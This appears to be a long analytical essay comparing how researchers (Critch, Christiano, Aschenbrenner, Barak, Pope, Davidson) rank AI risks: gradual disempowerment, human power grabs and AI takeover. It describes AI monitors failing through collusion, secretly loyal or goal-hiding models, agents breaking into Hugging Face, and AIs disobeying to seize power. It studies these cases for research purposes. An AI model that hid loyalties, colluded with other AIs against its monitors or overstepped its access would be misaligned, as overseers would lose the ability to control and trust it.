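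Critch had described it three years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In its main story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it replaces the managers, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow. Because they sell people excellent goods very cheaply, nobody can show a court that they have done any harm. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. In the end farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run out.

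Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending doesn't change. He compares the competition in these stories to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, if one company slows down or one AI system refuses to take part, another takes its place.

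In 2024, Critch proposed that humanity act like a special interest group and protect the industries that care for people, which is why he went into healthcare. One reader asked how people could keep protecting those industries without any economic, political or military power. Critch replied that people would have to keep some power, and that patients still had some as healthcare's customers. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of succeeding.

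### Culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond the economy. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because people could steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them could work without people. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence. Losing influence in one area also makes people more likely to lose it in the others. For example, people with less money have less say in politics.

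David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, went through the three areas in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts the economists' point that people could in principle always find work at some wage. But he says companies might not think hiring them is worth the trouble, just as they would not want to hire a 12-year-old for a dollar an hour. Once machines are better surgeons than people, putting a human in charge of an operation would look irresponsible, even to those who wish they could keep human surgeons.

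The second area is government. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries largely because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. A state that got its wealth from machines would no longer have that reason to treat them well. Citizens who lived on government payments would also have little to do except campaign for larger ones, which would give the government a motive to limit their influence.

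The argument about culture is less familiar. Customs that harmed their followers used to die out, often along with the group. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. When AIs produce much of the world's culture and exchange ideas with each other, harmful ideas could spread without dying out in this way. Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), considers this a great point, because culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive.

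Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for what else is needed. Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome if people solve alignment and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He doubts that humans would survive it for long. He also worries that people may fail to align superintelligence on the first try, so he sees the two dangers as coming one after the other.

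### Wouldn't aligned AI warn people?

The main objection is that people would have excellent advice from aligned AI. In the discussion of Critch's 2021 post, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a handful of governments control a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If AI were aligned well enough not to lie to its users about a coming disaster, it would tell presidents and generals that they would die along with everyone else. Because so few governments hold this much power, they could reach an agreement and enforce it on everyone else. Shulman concluded that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

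A commenter on Critch's 2024 post argued that most of the world's money and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction. These people might not agree that it is coming or on which policies would stop it. AI could help them agree on both, and a slow process would leave years for this.

Duvenaud calls aligned AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons to doubt that they would be enough. One is that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate to prevent it. Everyone may see a world war approaching while each side's attempts to protect itself make it more likely. Similarly, firms become more bureaucratic as they age, even though people at every company know this happens.

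Shulman partly answers this by arguing that leaders who did nothing would be killing themselves, so the problem is more like avoiding nuclear war, which governments have managed so far, than like sharing the cost of fighting climate change. This is persuasive for a danger with a clear deadline, but less so for a handover in which each year's concession is profitable and no single one is fatal. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also accepted that his argument would be weaker if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers.

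Duvenaud also doubts that everyone would get the good advice. A government is unlikely to let people use AI that is very good at organizing protests against it. Officials might have AI that does whatever they want, while everyone else has a restricted version. Citizens would then have little defence against losing their rights. This is a reason to fear power concentration, but it does not rebut Shulman's argument, which requires only that leaders be well informed.

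Taking advice can be a way of giving up control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person and an AI that can only talk. It measures the person's power by what they can guarantee no matter what the AI tells them. As they come to rely on the advice, they can guarantee less, although they remain free to ignore the advice and may not feel that they have lost anything. The measure counts less power as lost if the AI is benevolent, which makes the result less troubling in that case.

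Leaders might also trust AI with a job it does badly. Another participant in the 2021 discussion imagined well-meaning military AIs that are worse at bargaining than their owners think. Each makes hair-trigger threats because it believes they are the best strategy, and the war that follows is too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to be given such a role should be able to forecast the danger. The participant was less sure that leaders would choose a system that could forecast it.

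Jedlička's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) doesn't depend on AI advisers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make disempowerment worse and none that slow it down, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. He compares a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to walk through. But he doesn't expect their resistance to be peaceful. Fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives, so if he is right, a quiet decline is less likely but the future could still be dangerous.

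### What Critch and Christiano actually disagree about

Christiano's main complaint in 2021 was that Critch's story didn't explain why shareholders would end up with nothing if every company's AI was trying to benefit them. He argued that an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that the board would already have told the automated chief executive to stop checking that its decisions match what the board wants. In his scenario, it checks regularly at first, but this slows the company down and rivals skip their checks. The board tells it to stop, even after it warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every board wishes its rivals would slow down, but none can get the others to agree.

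Christiano then questioned how much companies would really gain by neglecting people. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner saves. If the average saver saves a fraction *a* and someone else saves *s*, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the second person's share of it has been multiplied by

*G*^(*s*/*a* − 1).

In Christiano's example, people save 99% on average, one person saves 95%, and the economy grows 10,000 times larger. He estimated that this person's share would fall by about half, though the simple formula gives a fall of only about a third. Either way the loss is slow, and he thinks keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a rich economy very little.

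The result depends on that last assumption. Someone who saved only half their income would see their share fall to about 1% of what it was, but they would still own about 100 times as much as before because the economy would be 10,000 times larger. This is good evidence against extinction through slow competition alone, provided that nobody takes their property. It is much weaker evidence against disempowerment, because someone whose share had shrunk that much would have very little influence.

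Critch replied that groups who care about people would try to keep up by copying or investing in groups who care only about growth. The growth-minded groups would all want the same simple thing, so they would cooperate more easily than their hosts could. Christiano asked for an example, and questioned why an American manufacturer would share its secrets with a Chinese one instead of selling them. Critch said that highly automated companies would be good at finding deals that benefit both sides. Christiano has the stronger case on this point, because Critch's answer does not explain why these companies would be better at finding such deals than governments with equally good AI.

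Critch wants companies to keep working on alignment, and Christiano agrees that better cooperation would help. They disagree about whether aligned AI is enough for people to coordinate. Christiano thinks coordination between reasonably aligned AIs is much the same problem that people already face with each other. Critch thinks competition between AIs creates a distinctive danger that needs its own research. On the same question, Duvenaud says that AI will both strengthen harmful competition and help people see and resist it, and that it is not clear which effect will be stronger.

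A technical breakthrough would not settle this disagreement. It would be more useful to see whether companies that trust their AI keep paying for slow human checks when their rivals don't, and whether governments with good forecasts agree on limits.

### Is society what is misaligned?

A defender of the single-crux hypothesis could say that Critch is a pessimist about alignment, because an economy that no longer serves people is misaligned with them, and so is a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to social systems as well as AI, and Duvenaud says that governments have stayed aligned because they needed people. On this reading, Critch and Christiano rank the risks differently because Critch thinks civilization is hard to align and Christiano thinks it is easier.

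Broadening "misalignment" in this way makes the hypothesis true by changing its meaning. A government that uses AI to ignore its citizens would count as misaligned, and so would an arms race that nobody wants. Power concentration and structural risk would both become kinds of misalignment, leaving few other risks to rank against it. The wider term would also hide a practical difference, which is that engineers might make an AI obey its owner by changing how they train it, but that would not produce a treaty or a tax system.

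Christiano has a better argument, because he keeps the ordinary meaning of "aligned". In his view, the automated chief executive in Critch's story is a misaligned AI. It keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board wants, and he calls that a paradigm example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". If an AI has a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million in a row right is practically zero. How much that matters depends on whether people can find and correct the mistakes, which one participant suggested was the crux of the disagreement. If a small team could check an AI in a couple of days, the AI would be only slightly misaligned. If checking it took a large part of the effort that went into training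 it, Christiano's description of it as misaligned would fit better.

A similar argument appears in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post. One commenter said that even if the technical side succeeded completely, nobody would know what to do next. Another replied that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is relevant to problems like gradual disempowerment.

Some of what Critch calls structural risk may be ordinary misalignment. If he moved more than 7.5 of the 50 percentage points he gives gradual replacement to loss of control, loss of control would rank first. But part of his argument would still hold even if AI met Christiano's standard. In one version of the story, a group within a country comes to value growth above human survival, its AI serves it faithfully, and other countries imitate it to keep up. Everyone's AI does what its owners want, and the remaining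 disagreement is about whether the rest of humanity could organize in time to stop those owners.

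## Aschenbrenner, Belrose and Barak: optimists about alignment who trust different institutions

In Critch's story, people lose control of the world without anyone seizing it. But AI that does what its owners want could also help one of them seize control, and optimists about alignment disagree about whom to fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, fears that a dictatorship will get superintelligence first, and wants the US government to take charge of building it. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks no government, company or AI should be in charge. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic about alignment than Aschenbrenner or Barak, and Pope worries that obedient AI will give rich and powerful people too much control over everyone else.

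### Aschenbrenner: democracies have to win the race

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, an essay from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem. Training models on people's ratings stops working when people can't judge the answers. For example, if an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had just invented, a human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a security flaw.

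Aschenbrenner expects researchers to muddle through in two stages. They would first align systems only somewhat smarter than people, using AI assistants that point out suspicious lines of code and tools that detect signs of lying inside a model. Millions of copies of those systems would then work out how to align their far more capable successors. He is very optimistic about the technical work, but he is scared because AI might go from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability in less than a year, so familiar methods could fail just as mistakes became catastrophic.

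Even so, he thinks misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries most about general chaos around superintelligence, including new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unforeseen dangers. He also warns against underrating authoritarianism, because superintelligence might let authoritarians rule for billions of years. His greatest concern is therefore a mixture of structural risk and misuse, followed by power concentration, though he gives no probabilities.

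In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner explains why he fears a rival's lead. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them. A dictator with robots programmed to obey would not face that danger, and could use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq was in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead in superintelligence might even allow one country to disable another's nuclear weapons, and that China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American labs' methods.

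A lead matters for alignment too. A six-month pause to make sure a system was safe would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. Aschenbrenner fears China partly because he thinks a close race would leave no time for alignment. The rest of his fear doesn't depend on alignment being hard, because the permanent dictatorship he describes needs AI that obeys.

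### Why he trusts the government with superintelligence

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might work for it under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Defense Department. He presents the project mainly as a forecast, but also considers it the least bad option. He argues that no start-up can protect its models from Chinese spies by itself, and that commercial competition could push companies to race through the most dangerous period.

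His argument about who should give the orders depends most on trust. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. The government already holds comparable power, since the US military could seize the country tomorrow. But laws, courts and norms, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, have restrained the military for hundreds of years. He notes that AI labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He was probably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

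Aschenbrenner describes himself as a strong believer in the private sector, and says he applied that belief to AGI until he joined an AI lab. The blogger Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, contrasts that belief with what Dubach considers a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner's change of mind is useful evidence about cruxes, because he attributes it to what he saw of the labs, not to a new view of how hard alignment is. However, he has also said that OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, which may have affected his opinion of AI companies.

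### Belrose and Pope: why easy control could be dangerous

Belrose and Pope set out their optimism in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Their essay is about losing control of AI, so this figure is probably not much of a guide to what people might do with AI that obeys them.

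Belrose and Pope also argue that it will be easy to give AI human values, even if it thinks too fast for people to supervise directly. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* replies that training favours answers that raters like, and that a capable system could produce such answers without being a system that raters would want.

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, Pope explained why easy control could also be dangerous. Developers can choose everything an AI sees, decide exactly what its training rewards and alter its internal workings. They can reset it after a failed experiment and try again. No employer or government has that much power over people. Training the most capable AI is also very expensive, which gives rich organizations an advantage.

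At present, rich people can't buy more intelligence for themselves, and have to persuade or pay others to work for them. Pope expects governments, companies and wealthy individuals to become able to turn money directly into loyal intelligence. He thinks societies probably can't recover from the most extreme levels of centralization this would allow. A government might not even need very advanced AI to tighten its control, since Pope thought GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already good enough at detecting forbidden opinions in people's messages. But running a model costs far less than training it, so many people can share its skills, which works against centralization.

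*The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of Pope, reports that he had become less worried about AI but still thought over-centralization deserved more public concern. He fears more effective censorship and a "values lock-in" that stops social progress.

In the model, easy control lowers *m*, the chance that AI is misaligned. It also raises *h*, the chance of a human takeover if AI is aligned, because whoever owns the AI can rely on it. This helps the single-crux hypothesis. If everyone who thought alignment was easy also raised *h*, optimists would have high thresholds as well as a low *m*, and beliefs about alignment would predict rankings well. But people's estimates of *h* also depend on which owners they think would abuse obedient AI.

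Pope thinks regulation can either spread power or concentrate it. A pause affecting all the leading labs would let others catch up, while a pause affecting only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. He thinks it would be very dangerous to let a government panel approve or reject uses of AI on broad grounds such as "appropriateness", and he would limit the panel to specific, measurable safety concerns.

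### Barak: "bounded misalignment" and the "hot mess"

Barak's view of alignment in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is close to Aschenbrenner's. He says nobody has solved the problem, but he is optimistic that investment and good execution can solve it without new discoveries.

Barak finds the "bounded misalignment" of current models encouraging. They may cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but they can already carry out long plans without, as far as he can tell, secretly pursuing unrelated goals. For example, one OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and even a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages.

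If misalignment is bounded, adding more AI monitors makes failures easier to catch. If each monitor misses a dangerous action 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that five monitors all miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Extra monitors don't help if they all share a hidden goal and cover for each other.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fit Barak's description, since they were working on a test that people had given them. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from that summer's incidents that AIs can secretly collude on difficult tasks. That is a problem for a plan that depends on AI monitors not colluding, even if the agents had no hidden long-term goal.

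Because scheming could be hard to detect if it emerged in more capable models, Barak wants companies to monitor models throughout training, so that they can catch it before a model becomes good at hiding it. As AI does more of the work of building its successors, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same. A simple version of this idea is

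*M*ₙ = *M*₀(1 + *r*)ⁿ,

where *M*₀ is the initial level of misalignment and *r* is the change in each generation. If each generation is 10% less misaligned than the last, only 12% of the original misalignment is left after 20 generations. If each is 10% more misaligned, the level is almost seven times higher. Small differences in how well companies do the work could therefore have very different results.

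Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it turns out badly, he guesses the reason will be a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and nobody can point to a single cause. He compares this to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict. The hot mess is mostly structural risk. Although he thinks it is the most likely bad outcome, he also says he is "particularly concerned" about concentration of power.

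In his example of a hot mess, people blame AI for job losses, and public opposition slows data centre construction. Companies save their scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, reserving them for national security and the labs' own research. China begins a secret programme. Eventually, one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

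This is much like the chaos Aschenbrenner fears most. But he thinks a secure government project could help prevent such a war, while in Barak's example, restricting AI to labs and national security helps cause it.

### How similar optimism leads to opposite policies

Aschenbrenner and Barak both want the United States to stay ahead of China, and Barak thinks a world dominated by China's current regime would not be free. They disagree about who should control AI inside the United States.

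Barak doubts that existing checks would restrain a government with powerful AI. If a president ordered officials to go after political opponents, some might resign or tell a journalist, but AI systems given the same order wouldn't. Surveillance laws don't account for AI that can identify anonymous people or make huge numbers of decisions automatically. Congress and the courts have also been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

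His answer is to give powerful AI to the institutions that oversee the government, and to journalists and ordinary citizens. The government could let an AI auditor see more secret documents than a human auditor, because it could erase the AI's memory afterwards. Officials also couldn't hide evidence from the AI by handing over too much paperwork.

Barak doesn't want to rely on AI refusing to help with a power grab. An AI in a secret facility may know too little about the outside world to recognize one, and armed forces will want models that reliably follow orders. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build AI that leaks state secrets on its own judgement.

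In *All Watched Over* (2026), which he wrote after discussing AGI with Altman, he argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a "safety conscious" lab or an aligned AI. He accepts that the risks are real, but notes that some of the threats Americans used to justify taking away people's freedom were also real, such as Soviet spies during the McCarthy period. He credits the country's success over 250 years to checks and balances, not to the quality of its presidents.

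Aschenbrenner thinks the American government is the safest place for superintelligence because checks and balances have restrained it for so long. Barak thinks checks and balances work because nobody holds all the power, so a monopoly on advanced AI would weaken them.

Aschenbrenner expects the restrictions on civilian use to be temporary. He thinks private companies could develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the immediate danger has passed, as they did with nuclear energy and jet aircraft. Barak doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future, and notes that bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes.

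Aschenbrenner opposes making AI completely open. He argues that China would then use American superintelligence, build more data centres and take over the world, and that terrorists and rogue states would get new weapons of mass destruction. He thinks having no government at all is more likely to lead to tyranny than to freedom.

Barak's proposal is less extreme. He accepts narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks. He also argues that if AI is reliable enough for national security or for training its successor, developers should be able to build good enough safeguards to share its benefits with the public. Monitoring could be one such safeguard. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst that could happen was a refusal, but not if monitoring could expose the whole plan. Barak acknowledges, however, that a billion users can attack a model in ways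 that a small group inside a closed facility can't. Safeguards that work in the facility may therefore fail when the model is released to the public.

Aschenbrenner and Barak also disagree about takeoff speed. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but he wants something closer to a wartime command because it may develop quickly. Barak considers a gradual loss of control more realistic than a sudden one, and expects some warning signs. If they agreed about speed, they might disagree less about the government's role.

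People's interests may also affect whom they trust. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks the biggest risk is one government or entity having too much power over AI. Meta and OpenAI both benefit from wide access to AI, which is a reason to examine Zuckerberg's and Barak's arguments carefully, but not to reject them.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

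In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups, which helps explain why trust matters. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could make their refusal ineffective.

The simplest way to stage a coup without people's cooperation is to replace them with AI loyal to one person. A head of state could insist that military AI put the leader's orders before the law. After a coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also replace even loyal supporters with AI.

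The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into the one after that. The armed forces might test a model carefully and still miss the loyalty, especially if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs. Researchers have already shown that a model can hide its true goal until it can act on it.

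A few people could also keep the strongest AI for themselves, perhaps by claiming that security required it. They would then have millions of AI planners, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could use. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions.

Davidson and colleagues combine these methods in a short story. In 2030, the US government brings advanced AI development into a single project, much as Aschenbrenner predicts. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will weaponize his technology, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to him. The military puts these systems in its drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, the director orders robots to surround the White House.

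Aschenbrenner's observation about the US military is the best argument against ranking this danger first. Many armies could have overthrown elected governments and didn't. Anyone who attempted an AI-enabled coup would also face powerful rivals with strong reasons to stop it. Davidson and colleagues agree that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards, because they can't be sure who would win. They consider AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover.

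But the historical safeguards depend on people. A general who refuses an illegal order can prevent a coup only if the leader needs the general's help. Aschenbrenner makes this point about dictatorships, where he expects obedient robots to end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. He also expects AI to run the American military. To trust American institutions as much as he does, he has to assume they will find a substitute for human refusal before the armed forces depend on AI. He suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate.

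This reply shows that the historical record is a poor guide to *h*, but it doesn't show that *h* is high. Powerful rivals could still stop a coup if they had strong AI of their own, which supports Barak's case for wide access. But fear of a coup could also make matters worse. One commenter on the report pointed out that leaders might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI labs or by racing faster against other countries.

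### How trust changes *h*

Trust affects *h* through beliefs about what different groups would do with a decisive lead in AI. The table below compares a national project to wide access, using invented figures.

| Who gains a decisive lead | National project | Wide access | Chance of using it to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authoritarian rival | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| One's own government | 70% | 5% | 5% or 35% |
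| A private company | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Nobody | 20% | 60% | 0% |

To find *h*, we multiply each group's chance of gaining a lead by its chance of using that lead to take over, and add the results. The two people below disagree only about their own government.

| | Chance that the government takes over if it leads | *h* with a national project | *h* with wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the government | 5% | 11.5% | 23% |
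| Distrusts the government | 35% | 32.5% | 25% |

The first person should prefer the national project and the second should prefer wide access. They would switch sides at about 23%.

Trust can also reverse their ranking of risks, even when they agree about alignment and about how dangerous misaligned AI is. Suppose both share the engineer's view that *m* is 20% and *t*, the chance that misaligned AI takes over, is 50%. Both then put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%. With a national project, the first person puts the chance of a human takeover at 9% and the second puts it at 26%, so only the second ranks human takeover as the greater risk.

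The choice of policy also depends on how much wide access would help the rival. If the rival's chance of gaining a lead stayed at 10%, with nobody leading in the remaining cases, *h* would be about 11% under either policy for the person who trusts the government, so the national project would have no advantage. Aschenbrenner's case therefore holds only if he is right about Chinese competition and espionage as well as about the American government.

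### What alignment still explains

A defender of the single-crux hypothesis can point out that Aschenbrenner, Belrose, Pope and Barak all think alignment is achievable, and that none considers misalignment the greatest risk. Which institutions they trust may determine whom they fear, but optimism about alignment could explain why they fear people more than AI. This is a good argument, especially when applied to Belrose and Pope, whose 1% estimate is so low that almost any serious concern about human misuse of power would rank higher.

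It works less well for Aschenbrenner, who thinks a failure of alignment could easily be catastrophic. Someone who shared his view of alignment but worried less about wars and dictators could rank misalignment first. Barak's "hot mess" isn't entirely separate from misalignment either, because smaller AI accidents could help cause the mess.

Someone who thinks alignment is easy may still not rank misalignment as a low risk. Byrnes argues that even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, competition and poor coordination would still be good reasons to worry about AI takeover, and Byrnes would still be pessimistic overall.

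If Aschenbrenner and Barak learned that alignment was easy, Aschenbrenner would still have reasons to want a government project, including Chinese espionage and the danger of a chief executive with too much power. Barak would still object to giving anyone a monopoly, and might object more strongly, since a would-be dictator needs reliably obedient AI.

They might move closer together if alignment turned out to be much harder than they expect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government could run such a project, recommends continually assessing whether the project is on track to control AI smarter than people, and being ready to abandon rapid development if it isn't. Aschenbrenner already favors using part of an American lead to work on alignment. Barak thinks the most compelling reason for a pause is to let alignment research catch up. But they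 would still have to agree on who should enforce a pause, and Barak warns that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power too.

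## Tom Davidson and his critics: whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

Aschenbrenner and Barak disagree about who might use AI to seize power. People also disagree about how bad it would be if someone succeeded. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. It is natural to assume the opposite, because a human ruler would at least have human values. Davidson posted the argument on LessWrong as rough notes, and Forethought, a research organisation, later published a revised version under the same title.

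### Why AI might have better values than people

Davidson begins by comparing a future AI with a person chosen at random. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards because evolution rewarded selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and many still gain from it during their lives. Society tries to punish selfish behaviour, but nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor what an AI does and even some of what it thinks, and can train it extensively to be kind, honest and open-minded. Davidson therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, although it might still seek power.

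The original *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* says that training only ever rewards AIs for being nice and helpful, which the revised version changes to "appearing nice and helpful". The change matters because an AI that merely acts well in front of its trainers would earn the same reward. Davidson accepts that training may increasingly reward superhuman AI for tricking people about how well it has done. He hopes developers can start with human-level AI, which they can still supervise, and work upwards.

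A commenter on the original post collected experiments on how AI treats others. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, compared with about 37% for people. But in another study, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once. The commenter added that the models had no real money at stake, so the results are weak evidence about how an AI would act if it could gain control of the world.

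### What a takeover says about whoever carried it out

Davidson compares the people and AIs that would try to take over the world, since the average person and the average AI may never try. This comparison makes him more worried about AI, because people know roughly how much human values vary but know much less about the values of future AI.

To see why this matters, suppose that values have a score, with an average of 0 for people and 1 for AI. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 3 for AI, and anyone scoring below a cut-off *c* seizes power. The average score of those who seize power is

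*μ* − *σ*·*φ*(*z*)/*Φ*(*z*), with *z* = (*c* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here *μ* is the average for the whole group, *σ* is its standard deviation, *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. If the cut-off is −2, the average is about −2.4 for people who seize power and −3.6 for AIs that do. The AIs that take over are therefore worse on average than the people who do, even though AIs as a whole are better on average.

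Davidson draws a graph like this but says the cut-off is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they ultimately want. An AI with excellent goals might take over to achieve them. A takeover would therefore be stronger evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible (willing to accept human control) than that they had failed to give it good values.

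Suppose, using invented figures, that training gives an AI good values 80% of the time. An AI with good values has a 10% chance of disobeying, and one with bad values has a 30% chance. The overall chance of disobedience is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 14%. If the AI does disobey, the chance that its values are good falls from 80% to 0.08/0.14, or 57%. If an AI with good values would disobey only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 12%. Davidson's argument therefore works only if AIs with good values would disobey fairly often. He suggests they might, because corrigibility could be unnatural for a capable AI in a way that good values are not.

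He also doubts that AI would care about things that make no sense to people. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn. AI values could still change as AI learns more about the world, but so could human values. A thousand years ago, for example, people might have said that only God was good.

### The kind of person who would take over

Davidson expects the people most likely to seize power to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy). They might also be sadistic or want revenge. An AI with strange goals might be indifferent to people, but it would have no obvious reason to make them suffer, and developers will try not to train it to be cruel.

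However, some bad behaviour is only a means to an end. A ruler who already controlled the world and had almost unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone, and might behave better than they did while gaining power.

Davidson also thinks competence matters a lot. An AI able to take over would probably be intelligent enough to avoid enormous mistakes, such as mishandling threats and commitments. He acknowledges that a human ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

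### Training on automated tasks

Davidson's main argument against his own view is that future AI may be trained very differently from the models he praises. As developers run out of internet text, they may train AI largely on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming, games and AI research. This would reward an AI for making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything unnecessary to the task. If an AI with those drives took over, it might do little that people would value, even if it wasn't cruel.

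A final round of training in good behaviour might not change this, because it would be a small part of the total training. The amount could also vary between industries, so that an AI counsellor might get a lot of training in kindness and an AI that runs a factory very little. Davidson suggests training an AI programmer inside a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and having people sometimes check how it treats them.

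He thinks AIs trained mainly on automated tasks might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value, because they would have varied goals, some of them good. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits his worry, since the agents showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone but did not respect other people's property.

### Would people at least survive a human ruler?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that whether a human takeover would be worse had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, when they were there. They recalled that various people on LessWrong had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. Davidson's arguments left the participant with the same impression, though with significant uncertainty. The participant may be Kokotajlo, who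 worked at the center before joining OpenAI and whom Davidson thanks for early comments. If so, the view fits his ranking of loss of control above concentration of power.

One critic's argument is the best one for that conclusion: almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, but many goals that an AI might accidentally learn would lead to extinction as a side effect. Another participant answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler spared his inner circle partly because he needed their help. A ruler who could replace everyone with AI might not need anyone's help, and might find AI companions funnier, kinder and more attractive than people. The critic thought that most human desires depend on other people, even the desire to make them cower in fear.

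The critic has the stronger argument on extinction, because even a cruel ruler would probably want some subjects. But an AI takeover may not kill everyone either. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at 25% if AI takes over. In the other 75% of cases, people would live under AI rule, and the comparison with a human takeover depends on how the AI would treat them.

One participant said that a human takeover might also be easier to recover from, because rulers grow old, die and change their minds. Another replied that a ruler would ask superintelligent AI how to make their power permanent, and the first agreed that AI could help the ruler become immortal.

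Someone else suggested that a dictator's cruelty would be mostly local, because few people who want power have strong feelings about other galaxies. The reply was that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to collect all the matter they could reach, leaving none for anyone else.

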